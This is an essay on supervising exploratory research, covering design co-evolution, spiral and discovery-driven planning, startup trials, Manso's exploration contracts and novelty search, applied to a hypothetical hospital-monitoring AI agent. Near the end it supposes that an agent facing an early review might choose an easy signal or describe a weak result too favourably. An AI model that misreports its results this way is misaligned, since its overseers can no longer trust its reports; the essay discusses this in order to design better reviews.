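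Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, studied whether designers revise a problem while solving it. They gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud while two cameras recorded them. They could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials, costs and passengers' opinions. The researchers had deliberately left these sheets somewhat vague and inconsistent. Five design teachers then graded the results without knowing how each designer had worked.

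All nine designers interpreted the brief differently, and they kept changing their interpretations. After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already worked that way. The designer decided to fix the toilets too, began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress litter, and asked to discuss this new interpretation with the railway. The judges gave this design their highest mark for creativity and second-highest overall.

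The designer with the best overall mark widened the task from a bin to a whole system, including how staff would carry the litter off the train, and then narrowed it again. The designer dropped the idea of a bin built into the seat because time was short. So the time limit affected which problem the designer solved as well as how good the solution was.

Dorst and Cross describe this as the "co-evolution" of problem and solution. A designer notices part of the problem, forms an idea, sees the problem differently because of that idea and changes the idea. A later study of a design team, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, also found regular episodes like this, often begun by the team leader. *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)* notes that researchers have used the term for several different ideas, so studies that report co-evolution may not all have found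 the same thing.

The experiment is good evidence that experienced designers work this way when free to, but weaker evidence that they should, because Dorst and Cross had no comparison group that had to settle the brief before starting. Nine people each working alone for an afternoon may also behave differently from a team with a year and a client.

Another of their findings matters when workers assess their own progress. Newspapers made up 40% of the litter in the bins, and all nine designers thought of collecting them separately. Each believed the idea was original and expected it to beat the competition. All 21 students in an earlier study with the same brief had thought of it too. The designers were sincerely excited, but a reviewer who had seen the other designs would have known the idea was common and would not have shared their excitement.

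### Agile methods in research groups

A two-week research sprint may produce nothing that works. A mathematician who spends one on a single lemma, for example, may finish with three failed arguments. Some teams respond by broadening what they count as output. In *Data Science and Agile (Frameworks for Effectiveness)*, Yan includes experimental results, findings and next steps among the valuable outcomes of a sprint.

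This is reasonable, but it loses much of what made working software a good measure. Receptionists can judge a booking page by using it. A finding that attention does not track accuracy is only as reliable as the experiment behind it, so checking it requires someone who understands that experiment.

Hicks and Foster, two computer scientists at the University of Maryland, kept Scrum's short meetings but dropped its sprints. Each advised six or seven doctoral students and had been seeing them individually once or twice a week. A student who got stuck might wait a week for advice, find that it didn't help and lose another week. Under their new system, SCORE, the whole group met three times a week for 15 minutes, standing up. Each student had a minute or two to describe recent progress, obstacles and plans. Reading a paper or working on a proof counted as progress, and a student could report that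 nothing had changed. Technical discussions took place in separate meetings, arranged as needed, that could last up to three hours.

At first Hicks and Foster also held a monthly meeting, inspired by Scrum's planning sessions, at which every student gave a 15-minute talk on results and plans. They abandoned it after a couple of months because the talks had become tedious, and later decided that the meeting had forced students to report results too early. Students now give a talk when they have something to present, such as a paper they have just submitted.

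Scheduling a review only when there is something to present avoids premature reports, but a student in a dead end may never have anything to present. The frequent status meetings are meant to catch such cases, and Hicks and Foster found that a couple of them were usually enough to show that someone was struggling. However, a student confidently pursuing a mistaken idea has progress to report at every meeting. Only a technical discussion would expose the mistake, and perhaps nobody will think to arrange one.

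The professors surveyed 13 students, eight of whom remembered the old system. None of the eight rated SCORE worse on any question. Their median rating rose by 2.5 points on a five-point scale for relations with fellow students, but by only half a point for relations with their adviser. These results are encouraging about morale but less informative about research, since the students were answering their own advisers and judging their own productivity. Shared offices and weekly lunches may also explain some of the improvement in group spirit.

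One student felt a need to show steady progress on the current project when meeting three times a week, whereas weekly goals had left a day or two for vague thoughts that might lead to a future project. The professors had insisted that students could report exploring a vague idea, but the student thought that most people, apart from the senior students, would be unwilling to do so.

In *Goal-Oriented Research is Its Own Discipline*, haoliyin, a researcher at a startup, proposes running the work on two timescales. The team treats its distant goal as research, with an uncertain route and a real chance of several pivots. It treats the next problem as engineering, with a clear definition, a ranked list of possible solutions and a fixed amount of time. If one sprint fails, the team plans another using what it has learned. If several in a row fail in similar ways, it should reconsider the goal.

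This advice comes from one person's experience, and it assumes that the team can always define the next problem well, which may be the hard part. But looking for similar failures is useful. Suppose the hospital agent tries three signals and each misses a different set of harmful changes. The signals may be weak, and a combination of them might work. If all three miss the same cases, in which the patients look unchanged but the relation between their records and outcomes has shifted, the agent has reason to suspect that no signal of this kind will catch them. That would justify changing the question. The agent needs short cycles to benefit from this, since three two-day sprints would use up all six days.

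## Milestones that test assumptions

A team working in short cycles learns quickly whether an idea works, but it still has to decide which idea to examine first. Some software engineers and innovation scholars recommend starting with whatever is most likely to make the project fail. They accept that nobody can name the deliverables of an exploratory task in advance, but a team can list the assumptions its project rests on, for example that customers will pay or that a signal exists, and plan on the first day how to test them.

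Each test is a learning milestone, which the team meets whatever the result. For example, the go/no-go criterion for the battery membrane requires it to survive 1,000 charging cycles, while the learning milestone requires only a sound test of whether it does. If a sound test shows that the membrane fails after 600 cycles, the team has met the learning milestone but not the go/no-go criterion.

### The largest risk first

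Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, drew a software project as a spiral that passes through the same steps again and again while its total cost grows. In each cycle the team does the following:

1. It sets out its objectives, the alternative ways of reaching them, and constraints such as cost.
2. It compares the alternatives and looks for uncertainties that could make the project fail.
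3. It tackles the most serious of these, perhaps with a prototype, a simulation or a survey of users.
4. It develops the next part of the product, in as much detail as the remaining risks justify, and plans the next cycle.
5. It holds a review, at which the main people concerned decide whether to commit to that plan.

Boehm measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by the size of that loss. A 10% chance of losing $5 million therefore ranks above a 50% chance of losing $200,000. He also treats the whole project as a hypothesis that some software would improve an organisation's work. The project ends if the hypothesis fails, for example because a better commercial product appears.

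Boehm's main example is a project at TRW, an American aerospace company, to make its programmers more productive. Five people worked part-time on the first cycle for two or three months, about two person-months in total. They found that one large shared computer would not suit a company whose projects had different security classifications. The second cycle took 12 person-months. The team made its goal more precise as it learned, and by this cycle the goal had changed from "significantly increase" productivity to doubling it in five years for $10,000 a person.

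According to Boehm, every project that fully used the resulting system became at least 50% more productive, and most doubled their productivity. This is an insider's account, and it compares the projects with a cost model's predictions, not with similar projects that worked another way.

### Evidence of feasibility

The original spiral model had no fixed points at which to compare progress or commit money. *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes three "anchor point" milestones, first published in 1996, that fill this gap. At the first, the team must show that at least one design makes business sense. At the second, it commits to a single design and must have removed each major risk or planned how to manage it. At the third, users receive a working system.

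At the two earlier points, reviewers examine the plans, requirements and prototype results alongside a "feasibility rationale", the team's evidence that a product built to the proposed design would do its job within the budget and schedule. If the evidence is inadequate, the team must rework the package. The specification may still have gaps, but only where a wrong guess would do little harm.

Another TRW project shows what such a review might catch. In the early 1980s a government customer wanted an information system for more than a thousand users, and the contract required it to respond in under a second. After the team had written 2,000 pages of requirements, its designers found that this speed would take more than 25 minicomputers and cost nearly $100 million. No one built a prototype and tried it on users until then. A four-second response satisfied them 90% of the time, and a system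 that slow would cost $30 million. The team could have tested the contract's assumption about users' patience before writing the requirements.

Boehm compares this way of funding a project to stud poker, where a player pays a little to see each new card and can fold in any round. Committing the full budget at the start is like betting everything on the first two cards.

### Working back from the required result

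McGrath and MacMillan (1995) wrote *Discovery-Driven Planning* for established companies entering unfamiliar markets. The article opens with expensive failures, including a fax service that cost Federal Express $600 million before the company dropped it. Managers in such cases often treat guesses as facts because they plan a new business as if it were a familiar one.

In discovery-driven planning, managers start with the profit that would make the venture worthwhile and work back to the revenue it would need and the costs it could bear. They call the result a reverse income statement. Next they list the assumptions behind those figures, placing near the top those that could make the venture fail if wrong and those that are cheap to test. They set a checkpoint for testing each assumption. After each test, they recalculate whether the required profit is still possible, and they postpone any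 large spending until the evidence justifies it.

Sometimes the calculation alone shows which assumption is weak. *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* gives the example of a proposed toy shop in Sacramento that would need to sell 20,000 items a year. About 60,000 children under nine live in the area, so one in three would have to be a customer, or one in six if each bought two items. The shop would have only 3,100 square feet to serve them. This shows the owner that the number of customers is the assumption to test first, before signing a lease.

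*Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work* (2008), a later teaching note by Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, defines success as the most useful learning for the least expenditure, so an owner who abandons the shop after an afternoon of calculations has succeeded by that definition.

### Pivot or persevere

Eric Ries, a software engineer and entrepreneur, popularised a faster version in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*. Founders write their guesses about matters such as customers and costs in the nine boxes of a one-page chart called a business model canvas. They turn each guess into a hypothesis with a measurable result, and rank the hypotheses by how much they matter and how much is already known about them. They test the hypotheses on real customers, often with a "minimum viable product", a cheap version of the product that is just good enough to test the hypothesis. After each test they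 decide whether to continue, change the plan ("pivot") or quit.

*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary entrepreneur in Dar es Salaam who wants to sell cooking gas to households that use charcoal. The entrepreneur interviews at least ten likely customers and learns that families want to cook faster and clean up less, while single people mainly want cheap, easy meals. Gas would not solve the single people's problem, so the entrepreneur drops them. About ten families then try a gas canister with a meter for a month, and their usage shows whether to put more money into the idea.

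### The hospital alarm again

The manager of the hospital project can also start from the required result. Suppose the alarm must catch at least half of all harmful changes and may go off for at most 5% of harmless ones. Any signal that triggers it must then appear at least 45 percentage points more often in harmful cases. The manager's new list, again with invented figures, could look like this:

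| Day | Assumption | Milestone | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every harmful change leaves a trace in the new rows | The agent has listed the ways accuracy can fall and worked out whether the new rows would look different in each | Limit the alarm to losses that leave a trace |
| 2 | Attention spreads out when accuracy falls | The agent has compared 30 harmful cases with 30 harmless ones, enough to detect a 45-point gap nine times in ten | Test another signal |
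| 3 | Published detectors miss many harmful changes | The agent has run two of them on the same 60 cases | Reconsider whether the hospital needs a new alarm |
| 4–6 | Chosen at the day-3 review | | |

Suppose attention spreads out in 12 of the harmful cases and 11 of the harmless ones. On the old list the agent would have missed its day-2 milestone, and the next three would have become meaningless. On the new list it has met the milestone, and the day-3 item still makes sense. The agent would miss the day-2 milestone if it tested only eight cases, or if a bug mixed up the two kinds, because then nobody would know whether attention works. (How strong a test must be before a negative result justifies abandoning a whole line of work is a harder question.)

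The day-1 item requires more thought than computing. Under the old plan, the agent learned only on day 3 that some losses of accuracy leave no trace. Under the new plan, it would know on the first evening that it had to narrow the question, but only because the manager had thought to list the assumption.

Learning milestones solve only part of the problem. An agent could meet all of them and end the week with only a list of signals that don't work. These milestones also suit experiments better than proofs. An experiment of known size ends roughly on schedule with some kind of answer, but a mathematician may spend two days on a lemma without proving or refuting it, which leaves it untested.

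### Trials with entrepreneurs

The best evidence that this approach changes people's decisions comes from randomised trials with entrepreneurs. Camuffo and three colleagues ran the first, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), with 116 startups in Milan in 2016. Founders in both the treatment and control groups attended five lectures and five coaching sessions over four months, and learned to fill in a business model canvas, interview customers and build a minimum viable product. The treatment group also learned to state a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it, test them rigorously and set decision rules before seeing the results.

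In Leaderonomics' *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?* (2020), Spina, one of the researchers, describes MiMoto, a company from the treatment group whose founders planned to rent sturdy electric scooters to students. They had 600 students each try one of ten models and found that most considered public transport as convenient as the scooters and cheaper. The answers suggested that commuters would be more interested, so the founders switched to young professionals and lighter scooters. The testing delayed their launch by two years, but more than 70,000 users eventually signed up.

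In that trial, the treated startups made 19 pivots and the control group made 11. Average revenue was €7,800 in the treated group and €900 in the control group. 24 treated startups dropped out, compared with 20 in the control group. Because the dropout figures were so close, the researchers did not conclude that the training made founders more likely to quit.

Three larger or similar-sized trials followed, and Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, analysed all four together. Interviewers telephoned the founders about once a month for up to 16 months, or nine in London. These are the estimated effects of the extra training:

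| Trial | Firms | Chance of quitting (percentage points) | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The effect on quitting is the most convincing because it is in the same direction in every trial and is large, given that only 34% of all the firms quit while the researchers were tracking them.

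The first trial's increase in pivots did not replicate. In the combined data, treated firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues call this more "focused" pivoting and think it happens because founders with a theory try their best ideas first. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

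The revenue effect is less certain. Many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few companies can change the average a lot. The combined estimate is statistically significant, but Turin's is the only individual trial with a significant effect.

### Whether the extra quitting was wise

Camuffo and colleagues treat quitting as a good result because it frees founders from projects with no future, but their model shows why it may not always be one. In the model, a founder estimates an idea's chance of success and commits if it exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, the founder pivots if the next idea looks likely to clear the threshold and quits if it doesn't.

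The training could help founders find good ideas sooner, which by itself would make them quit less. It could also make them more doubtful and so raise the threshold, which would make them quit more. Since treated founders did quit more, the researchers infer that doubt had the stronger effect on quitting. But a higher threshold stops good ideas as well as bad ones, and nobody knows what the abandoned companies would have earned, so the trials can't show how many of the extra exits were false stops. The higher average revenue suggests that the training helped overall. It doesn't establish the researchers' stronger claim, made about the first trial in Innovation Growth Lab's *Confused or unimaginative?*, that the training reduces both kinds of error.

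The control groups too learned to interview customers and run tests, so the trials measure only what theories, hypotheses and decision rules add to the usual lean startup tools. No group worked towards fixed deliverables.

To isolate the value of having a theory, Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned 151 agribusiness entrepreneurs in Tanzania to two versions of a 24-hour course. Both groups learned to test hypotheses, but only one learned to begin with an explanation of how the parts of the business fitted together. That group later earned more revenue and profit, and more often changed the core of the business and its operations together. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they quit, although a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

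This result suggests that an agent should explain the reasons for its assumptions as well as list them. In the hospital task, it should say why it expects attention to spread out when accuracy falls. If the reason is that the model processes data from unfamiliar patients differently, a failed attention test is also evidence against other signals based on unfamiliarity, and the agent can choose its next test accordingly.

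*When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?* covers 261 British entrepreneurs, apparently the same ones as in the London trial. Founders whose strategy was already well developed used the training to fine-tune it and outperformed. Those with less developed strategies went back and reconsidered the basics. An exploratory project resembles the second group, so it may not see the average revenue gain, at least not within nine months.

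### Assumptions missing from the list

A team can test every assumption on its list and still fail because of one it didn't list. Boehm describes a digital library project at the University of Southern California that chose a fast program for viewing large images. The program ran well only on Windows, although many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix machines. It passed its first review anyway because versions for those machines seemed to be on the way. They weren't, and the team wasted a good deal of work before switching to another program. Boehm thinks a representative of the Macintosh or Unix users would have made the team check sooner.

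Sometimes no such person exists, because nobody has yet met the problem. Jetter, Albar and Sperry (2016), in *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development*, interviewed 17 people from 12 companies and found that serious unknowns often surfaced late, after the company had approved a project's plans. Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking at every checkpoint what new concerns the team has found since the last one. It also helps to leave some time unassigned, as the hospital manager did with days 4 to 6. Neither precaution guarantees that anyone will think of the fatal assumption in time.

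### Tests that are too easy to pass

Teams that choose their own thresholds can choose convenient ones. Working back from the required result limits this, because the toy shop's owner can't lower the number of customers needed without lowering the profit. The hospital's 45-point gap comes from its requirements in the same way. But somebody still had to decide that the alarm should catch half of all harmful changes. If catching one in five were acceptable, a 15-point gap would be enough. And someone who wants to explain a phenomenon may have no required result to derive a threshold from.

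A team can also test the wrong assumptions. Jetter and colleagues recommend tracking how many of a project's assumptions have become tested knowledge. This is better than counting finished tasks, but a team that has tested nine minor assumptions and avoided the one that could end the project would appear to be 90% done. Boehm saw a similar danger in the spiral model. Inexperienced developers may work out the easy parts in detail and leave the hard ones vague, which gives an "illusion of progress" unless experienced reviewers notice. Reviewers therefore need to check the order of the assumptions on the list as well as the tests.

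Quick tests may also steer people towards ideas that are easy to validate. Agarwal and colleagues cite critics who fear that founders relying on these tests will pass over path-breaking ideas and reject some good ones. A survey can establish within days that customers dislike a scooter, but early results are much less informative about an idea that needs a year of development before it can work.

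### Founders and researchers

The trials' findings may also apply less to research than their references to scientists suggest. Founders can often test an idea by asking customers, but researchers may have to build equipment or invent a method first. Researchers have usually already learned to form hypotheses, so the same training might change their decisions less.

Another difference, which matters more for supervision, is that the founders in these trials set their own thresholds and decided for themselves whether to quit. Instructors gave them feedback during the course, but no outsider could stop a company that failed its test. The results are evidence that people make different decisions when they learn to test their own assumptions, but they don't show what happens when an outsider holds the list and can end the project.

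## The case for long stretches without interim review

When an outsider can end a project, researchers who expect an early review have a reason to choose projects that will look good by then. Some economists think this does more damage than mistaken decisions at the review, because it happens before any review takes place. Funders can't count ambitious ideas that were never proposed among the projects they wrongly stopped.

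The argument also weakens the funders' case for stopping dead ends early, which assumes that researchers would propose the same projects whatever the funder did. Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, raises this objection to a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, who recommend starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Researchers design projects around what they expect a funder to support. If they propose slow, ambitious work only when they are confident they will have time to finish it, a funder known for stopping projects early will receive fewer such proposals.

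### A known method and a new one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A worker has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a known method, try a new one or do as little as possible. Everyone knows how often the known method succeeds, but the only way to learn about the new one is to try it. The employer sees the results but not which method the worker used.

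Suppose the known method works half the time (all figures here are invented). The new method has a 45% chance of working on the first try. If it works, it is probably a good method, and its chance of working again rises to 80%. If it fails, its chance of working next time falls to about 16%, and the worker should go back to the known method.

A worker who uses the known method twice can expect one success. A worker who tries the new method first can expect 1.085: 0.45 in the first period, then 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 from continuing with the new method if it worked and 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 from returning to the known one if it didn't. The employer should therefore want the worker to try the new method, even though it is more likely than the known one to fail at first. With these figures, what the worker learns would make the new method worth trying even if its chance of success on the first try were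 only 39%. Over more periods that minimum chance would be lower still, since the worker could use a good method for longer.

The worker may see things differently. Suppose the new method takes extra effort, which the worker values at $50 each time. A worker who explores uses it once for certain and a second time with a probability of 45%, so the expected cost is $72.50. Whether exploring is worthwhile then depends on how the employer pays:

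| Employer's rule | Expected pay, known method | Expected pay, new method first | Gain from exploring after the extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for each success | $1,000 | $1,085 | $12.50 |
| $1,000 for each success, with dismissal after a first-period failure | $750 | $810 | −$12.50 |
| $1,700 for a second-period success, nothing for the first period | $850 | $1,079.50 | $157 |

Under the first rule, the worker has only a slight reason to explore, and the threat of dismissal is enough to remove it. The third rule costs the employer about as much but gives the worker a much stronger reason to explore, because an early failure costs the worker nothing and its lessons are useful later. It also doesn't reward idleness, since a worker who did nothing in the first period and then used the known method could expect $850, while exploring is worth $1,007 after accounting for the extra effort.

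The best contract for exploration in Manso's model has a similar structure. It pays nothing for early success and rewards later success, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even pay for early failure, because failing is then good evidence that the worker explored.

The threat of dismissal can help by discouraging idleness, the main danger when the new method takes the worker little extra effort. When the new method takes a lot more effort, the main danger is that the worker will stick to the known method, and the threat of dismissal makes this more likely. The employer may then do best by promising to keep the worker on even after a failure that would otherwise justify dismissal. Manso shows that a series of short contracts cannot fully replace this promise, and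 that in some cases no such series will persuade the worker to explore at all. A funder such as ARPA-E can't fully make this promise because it can intervene in a project at any time.

Manso also considers an employer who can judge early results better than the worker can. To encourage exploration, this employer must share its judgement, because the worker needs to know whether the new method failed before deciding what to do next. So the model supports frequent feedback, provided that the employer does not penalize the worker for bad news.

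### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions on people running a simulated lemonade stand. In each of 20 periods, players chose a location, recipe, colour and price from more than six million combinations, then saw their profit. In a letter to the players, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but lemonade sold there had to be sweeter and cheaper, so moving the stand alone was not enough.

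The researchers assigned players at random to different pay schemes:

| Pay scheme | Early choices outside the business district | Players at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment to players whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

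Players who received half of all profits tended to fine-tune the old manager's recipe. Those who earned a share of profits only in the second half of the game could experiment early without losing pay, then profit from what they found. They made the highest average profit over the whole game, at 111 francs (the game's currency) a period, compared with 96 for players who received half of all profits. Players on a fixed wage could also experiment without losing pay, but they had less reason to be careful, and only 55% kept good notes, compared with 82% of those paid from second-half profits.

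The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit of tolerating failure. Players had to make 800 francs in the first ten periods to continue, and many stayed in the business district to be sure of it. Paying 250 francs to those who missed the target restored some exploration. The last column of the table leaves out players whose game ended early (13 of the 71 who faced the threat without the payment and 21 of the 78 who were offered it). When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at where players stood after ten periods, the threat still reduced success, but the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

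Players could reach the 800-franc target without exploring, and Ederer and Manso write that their prediction depended on this. If the target had been out of reach in the business district, the same threat might have pushed players to look elsewhere for something better. The experiment is therefore evidence against reviews that safe work can pass. In the hospital task, a review that required "a working detector" on day 2 would be of this kind, because the agent could pass it by adapting a published detector.

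Pay schemes can also act as hints, since someone who earns nothing for the first half may infer that the designers want them to experiment. To control for this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 players both the full profit share and the delayed one, then had each roll a die to find out which applied. Of those who got the delayed share, 69% still finished at the school.

The game lasted about an hour and players earned $24 on average, so it can't show how a scientist would behave with a laboratory at stake. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to run the game again with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026, with no results.

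### Reports that have no consequences

Ederer and Manso changed how players earned money or whether they could continue, so they did not test the effect of review by itself. Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann (2021), in *Nudging innovation*, came closer. They ran the same kind of game in Strasbourg with 90 players, all of whom received half of their profits throughout. A third had to report their profits after periods 3, 6, 9 and 12, another third had to describe their strategy at the same points and explain why they chose it, and the rest made no reports. Nobody read the reports during the game, and they had no effect on pay.

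In the last period, players who made no reports earned an average of 146 thalers (the currency in this version), compared with 142 for those who reported profits and 133 for those who explained their strategy. With 30 players in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But the more risk-averse players seemed to explore less when they had to report, especially if they had to explain their strategy. The researchers had expected explaining to have the opposite effect.

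Profits were also lower in the reporting groups in the first period, before anyone had written a report. Matthewes and colleagues suggest that knowing about the reports in advance may have been enough to make players cautious, but chance differences between the groups could produce a similar result. The evidence that review damages exploration, even when nothing depends on the review, is therefore weak.

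### Scientists with five years of freedom

The best-known evidence from real research concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that funds biomedical scientists. In Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, three economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and held ordinary NIH grants. (Azoulay later also co-wrote the defence of ARPA-E's active management.)

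Hughes funds a scientist for five years at a time and lets them change direction. According to the economists, its investigators regard the first review as fairly lax. Reviewers mainly look for new projects with uncertain payoffs. The second review depends much more on results. Scientists who lose their appointment still get two years of funding while they look for other money. By contrast, an NIH grant pays for a described project, and the money stops at once if the agency doesn't renew it. Hughes's terms are therefore close to the optimal contract in Manso's model, with a lenient first review and a demanding second one.

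The economists estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more "flops", which are papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least successful work before the appointment. The economists saw the flops as a sign of risk-taking, and as hard to explain if Hughes had merely picked people who were already on the way up. But because total output rose by 39%, flops made up roughly the same share of papers as before, so they are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear.

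Nintil's main objection is that the two groups were very different from the start. Before their appointments, the Hughes scientists already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. By the end of the period, the unadjusted ratio had risen to 2.65. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the comparison group. In the working paper, as MIT News reported, Hughes scientists produced three times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, but only 50% more than 92 scientists with an NIH award for highly promising projects.

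Nintil also disputes the paper's claim that the typical NIH grant, known as an R01, lasts only three years. According to Nintil, fewer than 10% of R01s are that short, and they usually run for five years. The economists had pooled grants going back to 1960, when terms were shorter. If most of the control group had five-year grants, the two groups differed less in how long they could work undisturbed, and more in their freedom to change direction and in what happened if they failed.

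### What the weighting can and cannot answer

The economists knew that Hughes had picked unusually strong scientists, and they corrected for it in two ways. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from their record, including funding and the high-impact papers they had led, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like probable appointees. Second, they compared changes in output over time, so if one scientist had always published twice as much as another, that gap would not be credited to the award.

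These corrections account for differences that appear in the records and for gaps that stay constant, but not for promise that the institute's judges saw and that didn't show up in the records. Hughes interviewed candidates in the later stages of selection. If its judges could tell which of two similar scientists was about to do something remarkable, that scientist's output would have risen after the appointment even without the freedom. Nintil compares this to choosing fund managers by their past returns, when some had skill and others had luck, and only the skilled ones keep doing well.

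The economists' model of who got appointed explained only about 16% of the variation. Nintil thinks that much of the rest reflects good judgement by the institute, which would bias the comparison. If the rest were luck, the comparison would be more like a randomised trial. The economists partly address this concern by pointing out that the two groups' topics were similarly novel beforehand, and that similar panels had picked the prize winners at an earlier stage.

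The size of the effect also depends on the method. The economists admit that the method behind the 96% estimate is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. Their other main estimate is 43%, which is still large. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper did not mean the NIH should turn itself into Hughes, and called it "the first word on the topic, not the last".

Nintil also describes an evaluation of the NIH's five-year Pioneer Award for ambitious scientists. It had a better comparison group, the finalists who narrowly missed out. Experts rated the winners' best papers as more important than the finalists', but the finalists had slightly weaker records to begin with. For the same money, ordinary NIH grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. Funders who want a few exceptional papers may accept that tradeoff.

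Neither study isolates the effect of leaving people alone. Both awards combine time and freedom with prestige, and Hughes also reviews its scientists.

### Whether reviewers do punish risk

The case for long stretches assumes that reviewers treat risky work harshly. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, checked this with 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured the riskiness of each grant in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth:

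| Sign of risk | How much less often the NIH renewed the riskiest grants |
|---|---|
| Papers were either big hits or failures | 9.5 percentage points |
| Papers disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points |
| The scientist had moved away from their own past work | 6.9 points |
| The topic differed from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points |

The third row matters most for exploratory work because it suggests that scientists are penalized for pivoting. These are correlations, and some of the penalty may be deserved, since some risky projects are bad. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty is probably too large. It was larger in newer areas of research, and when the NIH did renew risky grants, inventors cited the resulting papers more often in patents.

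### When getting closer leads nowhere

In all these studies the harm comes from people protecting their income or reputation. The computer scientists Lehman and Stanley found a different problem that affects even a computer program, which has neither to protect.

*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) describes a program that evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The program kept the controllers with the best scores, made slightly altered copies of them and repeated the process. The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the exit. But in the hardest maze, the paths that led most directly towards the exit were dead ends, and the real route first took the robot away from it. The program therefore discarded controllers that began to find the real route, because they scored worse than ones that drove into a wall near the exit.

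Lehman and Stanley then tried a method they called novelty search. It ignored the exit and scored each controller by how far its finishing point was from those of earlier controllers. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there again scored very low, so the search spread to other parts of the maze until a robot happened to reach the exit. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three when controllers were rewarded for closeness to the exit.

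Reviewers who judge a project by how close it is to its goal can make the same mistake. By that standard, the hospital agent's discovery that some losses of accuracy can't be detected from the new patients' data would look like a setback.

The maze suited novelty search, however, because its outer wall limited where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened that wall, robots could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering farther away. Novelty search then rarely found the exit and did little better than rewarding robots for getting close to it. Research is more like the open maze. Thirty yes-or-no choices in the design of an experiment give more than a billion versions. The hospital agent could spend all six days measuring new signals that had nothing to do with accuracy.

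Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's finishing position, which makes sense in a maze because the task is to reach a position. In an open research question, knowing which differences matter is a large part of the problem. Because novelty search scored every attempt, it is evidence for judging early work by a different standard, but it provides little evidence about whether to judge early work at all.

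Stanley and Lehman later extended the argument to human innovation in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Watson, who admires the book, led a team that evaluates radical ideas at X, a technology company. *How Chasing After Nothing Accelerates Innovation* (Watson, 2018) describes how the team leaves its plan open and treats failed ideas as starting points for new ones. But the team combines this freedom to explore with early stops, dropping hopeless ideas as soon as it can.

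### What carries over to an AI agent

The argument is considerably weaker for an AI agent, which has no salary or career to lose and is not burdened by a laborious method in the way Manso's worker is. In the example above, the threat of dismissal tipped the worker towards the known method only because the new one took extra effort. If both methods took the same effort, a worker who earned the same for each success would expect $810 from trying the new method and $750 from keeping to the known one, even under threat of dismissal.

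Training could bring the problem back. Developers can train an agent by rewarding good results, which makes the behaviour behind them more likely. If they reward early and late success equally, the new method still comes out ahead in the example. The known method comes out ahead only if the early result counts more than 2.7 times as much as the later one, or more than 2.2 times if a failed review also ends the task. That could happen if most training tasks were short, so that the agent was rarely rewarded for work that took a long time to produce results. Such an agent might choose the known method on a six-day task even if poor early results carried no penalty.

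Instructions could have a similar effect. If the manager tells the hospital agent that a reviewer will stop it on day 2 unless it has a working signal, appearing to have one by then becomes part of its task. The agent might choose an easy signal or describe a weak result too favourably. The manager could avoid this by setting a learning milestone instead. A commitment period would not help, since it leaves the reviewer free to stop the work.

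Supervisors can also observe an agent more closely than Manso's employer can observe a worker. Manso notes that the employer needs to pay for results only because it can't observe the worker's actions perfectly. An agent's log records its commands and their output, so a reviewer can check whether the agent ran a fair test of a risky idea, although reading the log well takes time and expertise.

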